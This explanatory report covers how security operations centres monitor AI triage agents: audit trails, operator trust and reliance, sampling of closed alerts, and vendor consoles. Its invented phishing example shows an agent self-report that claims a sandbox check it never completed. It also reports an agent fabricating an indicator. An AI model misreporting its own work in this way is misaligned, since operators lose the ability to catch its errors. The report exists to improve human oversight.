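# Interfaces for monitoring AI in security operations centres: audit trails, operator trust and the quality of oversight

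## Security operations centres, AI agents and the record of their decisions

A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. It can be a dozen students and a few full-time staff at a university, or a company that guards other companies' networks for a fee. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research company, reports that there are thousands of SOCs and that no two are organised in exactly the same way, so a general account of their work will not fit any particular SOC exactly.

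AI systems now do part of that work by sorting alerts, investigating them and, in some places, acting on them. Staff who used to watch only the network now have to watch the AI as well. How well they do this depends partly on the console, the screen or set of screens on which they see both.

### From alert to response

SOCs learn of most attacks from an alert or a report. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from endpoint security, the protective software on laptops and servers, came first at 86%. Automated alerts from the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules over them, came next at 78%, followed by reports from users at 77%.

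Suppose an employee in the accounts department reports an email about an unpaid invoice. The report becomes an alert in a queue, and a tier 1 analyst first decides whether to close it or escalate it for investigation, a step called triage. If the analyst escalates it, a tier 2 analyst finds out who else received the email, who clicked the link and whether any user account showed unusual activity afterwards, then contains the damage by deleting the message, resetting passwords or cutting a laptop off the network. Tier 3 analysts do the slower work of examining malware, tuning detection rules and hunting for intruders that set off no alert. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth tier for governance, which covers policy, compliance and the big decisions in a crisis.

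Tier 1 work is mostly looking up and copying information. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students spent fourteen months in a university SOC and worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. For a typical alert, they looked up an outside address in a reputation service, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, identified the device from the network's address records, and found its owner in a registration portal. Judging the alert took a small fraction of the time.

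Nearly all of this effort goes into alerts that turn out not to be attacks, which explains much of the demand for automation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a million alerts contain 100 real ones. A classifier that caught 99% of the real ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would give analysts 99 attacks mixed with about 10,000 false alarms.

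### Where AI comes in

Security operations centres used classifiers before they used AI agents. Classifiers score or sort alerts that other tools have already generated, and Ndichu and colleagues' survey distinguishes this screening from the earlier detection step. Some classifiers filter out probable false alarms before any analyst sees them, some rank the remaining alerts, and some group related alerts into a single incident.

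Assistants built on large language models answer questions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, who used such models to summarise threat reports, turn plain English into SIEM queries and draft incident reports. One gave the model the manual for an unfamiliar wireless controller, followed by the controller's log. Most wanted to keep the models away from core decisions such as incident analysis, though the interviews began in January 2025 and opinions about models' abilities soon become outdated.

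An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as searches, queries and commands. Systems called agents differ in how much power they have. Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* classifies alerts as malicious or false without step-by-step human input and records its verdict and reasoning in Microsoft Defender, the company's security console. The Companion, the agent in the university SOC, gathers evidence and drafts a report, but all its tools are read-only, so it cannot close a ticket or disable an account.

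Mohsin and colleagues grade that power in five levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. Applied to the invoice email, they look like this:

| Level | What the AI does | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Nothing | An analyst checks the sender and link by hand |
| 1, assisted | Scores alerts and suggests steps | The alert arrives with a severity score; the analyst decides |
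| 2, semi-autonomous | Prepares an action and waits | The system proposes deleting the email; the analyst approves |
| 3, conditionally autonomous | Acts, and refers unusual cases | The system deletes the email or closes the alert; the analyst supervises |
| 4, fully autonomous | Runs the whole process | Staff set policy and audit decisions periodically |

They also propose a formula for how much autonomy a task should get: *A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*). *C* is the task's complexity, *R* its risk and *T* the analyst's trust, each between 0 and 1, and the two λs are weights. Trust is in turn a weighted sum of the system's explainability, its past performance and its certainty. One difficulty is that better explanations can be enough to remove the human supervisor, even if the agent is no better at recognising phishing. In an invented example where complexity, risk and both λs are 0.5,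 trust of 0.4 gives autonomy of 0.7, which is Level 3, and trust of 0.8 gives 0.9, which is Level 4. If explainability has a weight of 0.4 in the trust sum, raising it from 0 to 1 is enough to raise trust from 0.4 to 0.8.

In Crowley's survey, 79% of the 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow.

### Watching the network and watching the AI

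Analysts often use the same console to monitor the network and to monitor the AI that helps them do it. For example, a classifier might score an invoice email, and an analyst might then check whether the score is right. Microsoft's triage agent puts its verdicts in the product where analysts already handle incidents. Microsoft also provides a dashboard on its phishing agent's performance, which shows the number of incidents handled, the mean time to triage and the split between true and false positives. The company says this dashboard helps teams monitor accuracy and "build confidence".

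The overlap exists because an operator checking whether an agent was right to close the invoice alert needs the same evidence as anyone judging the alert in the first place: the email, the link and the sign-in records. The operator is the person, usually an analyst, who watches the AI's work and can accept, correct or stop it.

The drawback is that a quiet screen can mean either that nothing is happening or that the AI has wrongly closed the alerts that mattered. Nick Mitropoulos, a security consultant, calls this "the quiet comfort of the dashboard that shows green" in a comment in Crowley's report. A tier 2 analyst soon finds out if an agent wrongly escalates an alert, but one that it wrongly closes leaves the queue, and quite possibly nobody looks at it again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) accounts for this asymmetry in the design of an agent system, which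 must meet a stricter standard of evidence before it dismisses an alert. A chief information security officer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said the worry in SOCs had shifted from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks".

### One phishing alert and its records

Now give the invoice email to an agent at Level 3. The case is invented, but its outline follows the steps Microsoft describes for its phishing agent, and the tools are of the kind Microsoft lists for it. The agent reads the message, tries the link in a sandbox (an isolated machine for opening suspicious things safely), looks up the link's domain in a threat-intelligence feed and closes the alert as a false positive. The log, the stored and time-stamped record of events, contains these lines:

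```
09:14:07  mail system   user report received   message 4471
09:14:31  triage agent  tool call: open link   link 1
09:15:01  sandbox       no result: timed out   link 1
09:15:06  triage agent  tool call: reputation  domain of link 1
09:15:07  threat feed   0 matches              domain of link 1
09:15:20  triage agent  alert closed           false positive
```

The trace is the ordered record of this one agent run. It contains everything the agent received and did, including the full text of the email, each tool call with its complete result, and the comments the agent generated. The last comment reads: "Link opened in sandbox, no malicious behaviour seen. Domain has a clean reputation. Closing as false positive."

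That comment is a self-report, the AI's own account of what it did and why, and it is wrong. The link led to a fake login form, but the sandbox never opened the page. The feed had no entry for the domain, as expected for one registered the day before, and a missing entry is not evidence of a clean reputation.

A visual audit trail is a display made from logs or traces that lets a person follow how an AI reached a decision. If a designer built one here from the agent's comment, the operator would see "Closed: false positive" above two green ticks, one for the link and one for the reputation. If the designer instead used the tool results from the same run, the operator would see "Link: not opened, timed out" and "Reputation: no record". A hurried operator would probably accept the first display and pause at the second, though only an experiment can settle that.

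Something similar happened in the university SOC, where the Companion named a web subdomain as suspicious in a draft report. Banstola and colleagues found that the subdomain appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. It looked like every other indicator in the draft, and the analyst caught the fabrication only by asking where it had come from. Two faulty tool calls in the same deployment were much easier to spot because the tools returned errors.

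The Companion's interface keeps every reasoning step, tool call and raw response, so an analyst can trace a claim to the query behind it. Partway through the trial, the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup. The tool software captured these, and the text-only language model could not produce images, so the screenshots were evidence that the model could not have fabricated, unlike its prose.

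### Why a complete log can leave a black box

Several people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues thought of language models as black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose workings they cannot. One was an engineer who used the models every day and was still unsure what they did in the background.

More logging does not necessarily help. In the invoice case, the log records a timeout at 09:15:01 and a closure nineteen seconds later, but nothing that explains how one led to the other. The model may have treated the timeout as a clean result, or the deciding factor may have been the empty reputation lookup or the email's businesslike wording. The model calculated its verdict using an enormous number of learned weights (the model behind most of the Companion's runs has 30 billion parameters), and an event log does not record that calculation in any form an operator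 could read. The agent's comments are more output from the same model. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a language model can give sound-looking reasoning for a wrong answer, in which case an explanation could make matters worse.

A system can also be a black box because its trace is too long to read in the time available. If the trace runs to hundreds of entries and the operator has a minute, the operator is unlikely to notice the timeout.

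An operator can still do a good deal without seeing inside the model. For example, the operator can reopen the invoice case without knowing why the agent closed the alert, as long as the record shows that the link check failed.

### Trust, reliance and the quality of oversight

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust in AI from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the operator's behaviour in accepting or rejecting the AI's output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, time pressure and the wish to avoid risk. For example, an analyst who distrusts the agent may still leave the invoice alert closed because forty more are waiting. Another may think highly of the agent but reopen every closure because the manager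 insists.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, as the first analyst does here, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Thurner and colleagues gave practitioners five risks to rate, and overreliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

Banstola and colleagues found that, on 108 tickets analysts ran through the Companion, the analysts kept at least some of its text on 91% and its verdict on 67%. These figures measure reliance, not accuracy. Nobody independently reworked the tickets, so some of the 72 shared verdicts may be wrong. The disagreements are just as hard to score. Of 40 alerts that the Companion marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those came from one rule that flags a kind of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the Companion had no tool that could have supplied that fact.

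Assessing oversight quality requires measuring how many of the AI's errors operators catch, how many correct outputs they wrongly reject, and how long their reviews take. Suppose an agent closes 200 alerts and gets 10 of them wrong. An operator who approves every decision is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. An operator who reinvestigates every alert from scratch may catch all 10, but then the agent has saved no work. Because the errors are rare, it is also hard for operators to stay attentive, especially if people tend to defer to automation that is usually right.

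A display could improve those numbers or produce false confidence, which is greater certainty without greater accuracy. The Companion's screenshots show how hard it is to tell which has happened. In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion on almost none of the SOC's tickets. After screenshots and later a new report layout were added, its share rose, reaching 47.9% for the last four weeks. Banstola and colleagues credit the screenshots with the largest shift in adoption and note that the Companion's substantive work had stayed the same. The analysts could now check its evidence at a glance, which is a good reason to rely on it more, but a wrong verdict would also have come with screenshots. The ticket counts are not enough to tell whether the display changed what the analysts caught or only how sure they felt.

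## Listing the decisions operators must make

It is better to design a console around the decisions an operator has to make than around whatever the agent logs. If the console shows everything logged, an operator with only a minute to spare has to work out which parts matter. The operator has to decide whether to do any of the following: accept the AI's closure of an alert, escalate an alert, approve an action the AI has prepared, stop an agent, or report a fault in the AI.

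| Decision | Evidence needed | Time available | Cost of doing it wrongly | Cost of wrongly not doing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a closure | What the AI checked, what came back, which checks failed | Minutes | An attack leaves the queue | An analyst reworks a harmless alert |
| Escalate | The same, plus related alerts and the machine's owner | Minutes | Tier 2 loses time | The attack continues until something else reveals it |
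| Approve an action | Its exact target, its effect and how to undo it | Minutes, fewer if the attack is spreading | Staff lose a working account or service | The attacker keeps access |
| Stop an agent | What it is doing now and what it has already changed | Seconds | A half-finished job, perhaps a half-contained attack | More damage with each step |
| Report a fault | The trace and the correct answer | Hours or days | A "fix" that hides real attacks | The same error again |

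### Closing and escalating

*Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025) puts the usual triage window at one to five minutes per alert. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues measured a median of 11.5 minutes per ticket with the Companion, including any interruptions.

*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) examines what analysts look at when they investigate an alert. Five interns at a commercial SOC thought aloud through 400 investigations, and the paper sorts the evidence into four kinds: whether the detection rule is relevant to this customer, what other alerts surround this one, what the internal machine was doing, and signs of the attack itself, such as a bad reputation for the outside address. In an earlier study, the odds of classifying an alert correctly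 rose by 167% when analysts worked through all four in order. Left to themselves, the interns looked at the machine's behaviour in 97% of investigations and at each of the other kinds in roughly half.

Skipping evidence was sometimes sensible. In 24 investigations, an intern dismissed the alert because the web server had returned a 404 error, meaning that the page did not exist, so it hardly mattered whether the site was malicious. But real attacks took a median of eight actions to investigate, compared with four for other alerts, so a manager who bases the time allowed per alert on the average will leave too little time to investigate real attacks.

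Wrongly dismissing an attack does far more harm than escalating an alert needlessly, so designers can lower the score at which the AI flags an alert. However, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how such signals affect escalation decisions when one error is more harmful than the other.

Operators may rarely reject a closure. The Companion labelled 38 of its 108 tickets benign, and Banstola and colleagues' counts imply that analysts agreed every time. In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion labelled an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. The counts would be the same whether the Companion was right about all 38 or analysts stopped looking once they read "benign".

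In some products, nobody on shift approves the AI's decision to close an alert. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, describes a workflow in which an engineer or SOC manager chooses the model, the detection rules it covers and the confidence it needs. Automatic closing is off by default. Whoever turns it on in the settings in effect accepts thousands of closures in advance, and a tier 1 analyst who would have disagreed with one of them has to find it.

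### Approving, stopping and reporting faults

The agent might propose disabling the account of someone in the finance department. If the alert is false, that employee cannot work, and if the agent has picked an account that runs the payroll software, nobody gets paid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) similarly warns that platforms that automate security responses may significantly disrupt services if they act on ordinary network activity.

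*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on AI autonomy in software security, sets two conditions for approval. The person must see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain it is, and must form a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. The second condition is hard to meet in a console, because a request for approval is already a recommendation. A designer could show the evidence and ask the operator what to do before revealing the agent's proposal. This takes time during an attack, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

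Operators also need to be able to reject a recommended action while keeping the findings. On 34 of the 108 Companion tickets, analysts deleted the recommended action but kept nearly as much of the draft as on the other tickets (a median text match of 94%, compared with 97%). A console with one "approve" button for the whole report would force them to accept or reject both together.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* would let agents act without asking only if their actions are reversible and have limited consequences, and a person can halt them in real time. The operator also needs a list of completed changes next to the stop button, because an agent halted halfway through containing an intruder may have cut off one laptop and left the intruder signed in on another.

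Reporting a fault is the least urgent of the five decisions and probably the easiest to skip. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets; otherwise they mostly used its draft or ignored it. On 12 tickets they filled in by hand a device, user or payload detail that the Companion's tools had failed to find. If an analyst fills such a gap without reporting it, the agent's maintainers may never learn of it. A one-click report that attaches the trace would help.

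Fault reports can do harm too. If a report of a false alarm leads to an exception in a detection rule, the exception can outlast the reason for it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such suppressions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. The analyst may also be right about the verdict and wrong about the cause. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six past cases from their own SOC, with about five minutes for each and no AI. The analysts classified 60 of 72 correctly but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In a case caused by ordinary developer traffic, 11 of the 12 classified it correctly, but only one of them could explain why. Maintainers should therefore check the analyst's explanation against the trace before they change anything.

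### A thousand alerts

Suppose that 1,000 alerts arrive and 20 of them are real attacks. The AI catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 49 harmless alerts.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for the operator | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Closed by the AI | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The operator sees 67 alerts, of which 27% are real attacks. This is an easy queue by SOC standards, and at three minutes per alert it takes less than three and a half hours to review. But even a careful operator can find at most 18 of the 20 attacks in it, because the other two are among the 933 closed alerts, where about one alert in 467 is an attack.

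Overall accuracy does not help in spotting the problem. This AI is correct on 94.9% of alerts, whereas an AI that closed every alert without looking would be correct on 98%.

So the console has to let people sample the closed alerts, though a small sample will probably miss both attacks. A random 50 closures, which take two and a half hours to review at three minutes each, have about a 10% chance of including one or both. For an even chance, someone has to review about 270, which takes more than thirteen hours, and they must still recognise the attack when they see it. Finding no attacks in a sample is also weak reassurance. If the AI had missed 25 attacks among those 933 closures, a random 100 would still contain none of them about one time in 18.

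Reviewers can do much better by looking where errors are likely. Suppose that 60 of the closures involved a check that failed or returned nothing, like the sandbox timeout in the invoice case, and that one of the missed attacks is among them. Someone reviewing those 60 would see the closure containing that attack, while a random sample of 60 would have only about a 6% chance of including it. However, a targeted search finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to search for, and its results cannot be used to estimate how many attacks the AI misses overall.

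A console should therefore offer both a random sample of closed alerts and filters for failed checks, particular detection rules and important machines. As with approvals, reviewers should see the raw evidence and record their own verdict before they see the AI's. The console should also count how many randomly sampled closures people have reviewed and how many were wrong, so that the SOC can estimate how many of the unreviewed closures are wrong.

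How much sampling matters depends on the AI's error rates. The AI in this example misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security incidents, reports that one agent missed only 14 of 475 real incidents (3%) but wrongly flagged 85 of 319 harmless ones (27%). If those rates held for the same 1,000 alerts, the agent would flag about 280, of which 7% would be real. Only about one in 1,200 closed alerts would be an attack, so the operator's main problem would be getting through the queue of flagged alerts.

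### What analysts say they want

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) asked SOC staff how much to show about each alert. They surveyed 248 people with at least a year's experience, using screenshots of dashboards with confidence scores, attack timelines and feature attributions (which show how much each detail of an alert contributed to the verdict). They then interviewed 24 analysts on four continents: nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3 or similar senior roles. The paper gives no percentages from the survey, so its findings rest mainly on the interviews.

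The clearest finding is that analysts wanted evidence and next steps more than an explanation of how the model worked. During triage they looked for the suspicious sender or the known-bad domain, then for what to do about it. One said that "diving into deep algorithm explanations slows me down". Few mentioned using feature charts or uncertainty fields in real time.

They also wanted context. A 92% confidence score meant little to one SOC manager without knowing where it came from. Another participant complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it was protecting. Much the same gap left the Companion uncertain about students' network tunnels. Several participants wanted related alerts combined, so that a phishing email and a later increase in someone's privileges would appear as parts of the same attack.

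Rastogi and colleagues also report that participants were consistently willing to accept explained outputs even when the AI was less accurate. The support for this is thin and seems to come from one analyst, who said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it was right. The claim about learning is only a hope. Nobody in the study had to choose between an accurate AI with no explanation and a less accurate one with a good explanation.

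Accepting a less accurate AI to get explanations would be a bad choice in the 1,000-alert example. If the AI with explanations caught 16 attacks and the one without caught 18, the two extra missed attacks would be among the closed alerts, where hardly anyone would read the explanations.

### The trust-explainability curve

Rastogi and colleagues drew a "trust-explainability curve" from the interviews. Trust is low when the AI gives no explanation, peaks with a moderate amount of detail, and falls again as the detail becomes overwhelming. If the curve is right, a designer should give each kind of analyst the amount of detail at which their trust peaks.

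The researchers made the curve by cutting the interviews into short statements, labelling each one for the levels of detail and trust it expressed, and averaging the trust scores at each level of detail. The paper prints 20 of these statements, from ten analysts, with trust scored out of ten. The averages are 4.75 for low detail, 6.5 for medium and 8.3 for high. Trust rises at each level, so the published numbers do not support the curve's peak and subsequent fall. The fall may be in the statements that the paper leaves out for lack of space, and some interviewees did say that they would ignore long-winded justifications.

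The labels are also doubtful. In one statement labelled high detail, with a trust score of nine, the operator praises the "immediate action steps" because they reduce panic. The operator likes clear instructions, which are very different from overwhelming detail.

Even a well-measured curve of this kind would show how much analysts say they trust the AI, not how many of its errors they catch. Security analysts are not especially good judges of their own reasoning. Moosmann and colleagues found that neither confidence nor experience was associated with better explanations, and a participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest. Participants often complained of missing information when nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. In an interview, they might well have asked for more data, when they needed help finding the data they had.

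### Showing each role a different amount

*Too Much to Trust?* proposes a framework called CORTEX, which adjusts explanations to the analyst's role, the severity of the alert and the stage of the work. It is unrelated to the triage system in *CORTEX* (2025). The framework has four parts. One holds each analyst's tier and access rights, and another gathers threat intelligence and the organisation's own history. A generator assembles the explanation in layers, and a feedback module tracks which panels analysts open so it can adjust what they see by default.

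For a phishing alert, a tier 1 analyst would see the label "spearphishing", a threat score of 91 out of 100, a note that the sender's domain is known to be malicious, and an instruction to isolate the device. A tier 2 analyst would also see when the email arrived, when someone opened it, when its macro ran, whose device it was, and why the system flagged the message. A tier 3 analyst would get the feature attributions and details of the model and its training data.

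There are good reasons for layering of this sort. Tier 1 analysts have only a few minutes per alert and cannot read everything, and one of the weakest performers in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise struggled with the load of the SIEM-style interface. Rastogi and colleagues also describe a simulated test in which analysts triaged ten alerts. Average time fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 with CORTEX, and reported mental workload fell by 18%. They do not report how many analysts took part or how many errors the analysts caught. Their measure of "trust accuracy", which rose from 64% to 82%, is how often people's trust matched the model's own confidence, so an analyst who fully trusted a confident wrong answer would score well.

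Junior staff risk seeing too little to challenge the system's output. An analyst given only a label, a score of 91 and an instruction has almost no grounds for refusing. Rastogi and colleagues warn that tier 1 analysts may put blind faith in an authoritative-looking explanation they do not fully understand. Yet their access controls would close some material to tier 1 altogether, not just hide it by default. One of their interviewees complained about this kind of restriction.

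The problem is worse when the AI wrongly closes an alert. In CORTEX's example workflow, the fuller view opens when an analyst escalates the alert, but a wrongly closed alert is never escalated. The person best placed to catch the error would therefore have the least detailed view of it. If analysts stop opening the panel that lists failed checks, the feedback module could also lead the system to make that panel less prominent.

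Kersten and colleagues added a panel to the SIEM with a tab for each of their four kinds of evidence. It filled in the easy items automatically and supplied ready-made queries for others. Four new interns with three months' experience used it for 36 investigations. They checked the rule's relevance every time, related alerts 89% of the time and attack evidence 86% of the time. On real attacks they needed a median of 5.5 actions, compared with eight for the earlier group. The groups were tiny and worked about a year apart, and the comparison measured evidence gathered, not correct verdicts. Still, the interns handled more evidence with less effort when the panel organised it for them.

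That suggests showing information in layers by default and letting everyone who has to judge the alert open every layer. The first layer should contain whatever could change the decision. In the invoice case, the tier 1 analyst's first screen has to show "Link: not opened, timed out", while the model's version number can be a click away.

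## What current consoles show and how analysts use them

The triage agents that Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike sell in 2026 show the operator roughly the same things first, a verdict and a short explanation. But when analysts at one security company could ask a language model anything, they rarely asked it for a verdict.

### Microsoft's card and step diagram

When an alert arrives, Microsoft's agent assigns it to itself and tags the incident, so an operator can filter the queue for the agent's work. If the agent classifies the alert as malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst. If it classifies the alert as a false alarm, it resolves the alert without human approval.

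The result appears on a card beside the incident. According to Microsoft, the card gives the verdict and highlights "key pieces of incriminating evidence". A link opens a diagram of the agent's workflow, with what Microsoft describes as all the intermediate steps and outcomes. (Experiments on whether such diagrams help people catch errors come later.)

This display is sensible for an alert that the agent has flagged, but less so for a closed alert, where the operator needs to know which checks failed. In the invoice case there was nothing incriminating to highlight. The step diagram might well show the timeout, but somebody would have to open it for an alert that the agent had already resolved.

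Microsoft has put more thought into corrections. An analyst who changes a verdict can write a reason in plain English, but the agent learns from it only if the analyst ticks a separate option. The analyst can then preview the "lesson" the agent would draw before saving it. A feedback page lists each correction with the original verdict, the lesson, its author and whether the agent is using it, so an administrator can find and reject a lesson that might hide real attacks. Teaching works only for email alerts, and only once per alert. Removing the agent deletes all the feedback, including the record of what analysts taught it.

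Anyone who views the agent's results needs at least the same permissions as the agent, so no reviewer judges a verdict with less access than the agent had. The drawback is that if a SOC's tier 1 analysts have narrower access than the agent, the SOC must widen it or keep them out of the review.

The agent's performance page covers activity, speed and computing use, but Microsoft's documentation mentions neither a confidence score for each verdict nor an error rate. A SOC could count how often analysts change verdicts, but that would miss errors in verdicts that nobody reviewed.

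### Google's timeline and CrowdStrike's score

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a summary at the top of each investigation that gives the agent's verdict, its confidence level and an explanation. Below the summary are a timeline of the agent's steps and suggestions for what to do next.

| | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | True or false positive | True or false positive |
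| Confidence | None described | A level beside the verdict |
| Steps | Diagram | Timeline |
| Feedback | Written reason, which can become a lesson | Thumbs up or down |
| Performance figures | Activity, time to triage, computing use | Volume, agent performance, user feedback |
| Audit log | In Microsoft Purview, the company's compliance product | An administrator must switch it on |

An operator can also rerun Google's investigation, and each run gets its own entry in the list. This is an easy way to check whether the agent reaches the same verdict again, although it may make the same mistake both times.

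Some alerts get very little investigation. Google's agent first checks the alert's own details, and if it classes the alert as low risk, it stops before looking up any address or file. The agent does not queue or automatically analyse alerts that exceed its limit. A console therefore has to distinguish between alerts the agent investigated and found harmless, alerts it dismissed at the first step, and alerts it never examined, because all three could otherwise look the same.

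In 2025 Google Cloud promised a "fully transparent audit log" of the agent's evidence, reasoning and decisions. What the current documentation calls "audit logging" appears to be narrower. Its two example log entries are the calls that start and retrieve an investigation, while the agent's evidence and reasoning appear in the timeline. Buyers who are offered an "audit log" should ask whether it includes the agent's evidence and reasoning or only calls like these.

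A verdict may also trigger an action before anyone reads it. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* explains how to connect the agent to a playbook, an automated sequence of responses, so that a "malicious" verdict immediately cuts a machine off the network. The operator then needs to see the action next to the verdict and have a way to undo it.

CrowdStrike says its agent, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, produces a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. Customers can set confidence thresholds for automated triage, a company spokesperson said in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025). This lets the SOC control how much the agent does alone, but a threshold of 90% is useful only if the SOC knows how often verdicts scored 90% are right.

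### What the vendors' figures measure

CrowdStrike claims over 98% accuracy for its agent, measured against the decisions of its own managed detection team, which also worked closely on developing the agent. The figure therefore measures how often the agent agrees with CrowdStrike's analysts, including when they are wrong. It does not measure how many attacks the agent misses, since an AI that closed every alert could score about as high.

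TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports Google's claim that the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and does a typical 30-minute manual analysis in a minute. But according to Google's documentation, the agent's investigation takes 60 seconds on average, and an operator who wants to check the result still has to read it.

### What analysts ask when they can ask anything

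The best record of what analysts want from a language model comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of the company's analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. eSentire partly funded the study, which was a joint project with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

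In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about commands, typically what a line of code from an alert did. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% were requests for a judgement, such as "is this malicious?". Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to get evidence and decide for themselves. They recommend that consoles show log excerpts and command traces by default during investigations and leave out the label, which is nearly the opposite of what the three vendors do.

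There are good reasons not to put much weight on the 4%. GPT-4 ran in a separate browser window with no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain what a command did, but it could not check whether an administrator ran the same command every week, so it made little sense to ask it for a verdict.

Analysts may also have received verdicts they did not ask for. Singh and colleagues note that the model's explanations of commands often included suspicious behaviour and an inference about the command's purpose. An analyst who asks what a command does and learns that it tries to log in without a password has more or less been told that the command is suspicious.

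Use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. The most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers excluded the heaviest users. A few analysts stopped using the model after it failed, including one who got two wrong answers in a row. Others saw errors and kept using it for months. Only errors that the analysts noticed could have led them to stop.

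The trial did not measure accuracy or speed, so nobody knows whether the explanations led to better decisions. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up with two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

### Checking the agent's work

Practitioners mostly like the speed of these tools but doubt their reliability. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, examined 892 posts written on Reddit security forums between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the opinions about efficiency, 54 were positive and 10 negative; of those about reliability, 3 were positive and 55 negative.

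Checking can use up the time that the AI saves. One poster reported that an AI tool had cut the average time to triage an alert from around 45 minutes to under two, though the team did not let it take actions. Another, whose employer had replaced its older automation with an AI-driven workflow, reported spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Only five posts described handing whole classes of work to a fully autonomous system. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were or where they worked, so these are anecdotes, but they show how much the effort spent on checking can vary.

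Practitioners also sometimes skip checking a model's output. A few of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed admitted to this, and the true number may be higher, since interviewees may overstate how careful they are. One SOC manager said that when the tool works well, someone skips a review because that is easier, and after enough skipped reviews the model is making decisions without anyone having noticed the change.

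*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an earlier version of the Companion and includes a case from the university SOC that shows what a reviewer has to catch. An alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. The agent found that the request matched a known attack signature and that a reputation service had flagged the sender, so it called the alert malicious and recommended isolating the web server. When the analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, it found a request for an image whose filename happened to contain "Reverse(1)" and changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

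Both of the agent's original pieces of evidence were genuine, so a card that highlighted them would have looked convincing. A step diagram would have helped only an operator who noticed that a step was missing. The system prompt printed with the paper includes instructions to inspect web traffic and not to rely too heavily on reputation scores, which the researchers may have added after this failure. But an instruction to run a check doesn't prove that the agent ran it, so a console should list the expected checks for each type of alert and mark any the agent skipped.

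Banstola and colleagues also timed eight tickets, each handled once by hand and once with the agent, and report that the agent cut the time by about 40%. The people doing the timing had built the tool, and whoever handled a ticket the second time already knew the case. The agent's total time was 56% lower on the four tickets done by hand first, but only 4% lower on the four done with the agent first. It is fairer to compare only first attempts, which took about 16 minutes per ticket by hand and 10 with the agent. That is a useful saving, but it comes from comparing four tickets with four different ones.

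Analysts also need to know what data the agent can access. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, describes how two graduate students spent six months in a company's SOC and built AI tools with its analysts. At first, confusion was widespread about how to use the tools and what data they could access, and the students had to rework the interface. The SOC's security vendor had its own AI tool for writing database queries, but it was of limited use because the vendor was not allowed to see some of the data behind the alerts. A blank result from such a tool could mean either that no matching event occurred or that the tool lacked access to the relevant data.

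A month after the students left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use. This is encouraging, given how many security tools people abandon, but it does not show how many errors anyone caught.

### How many SOCs use these tools

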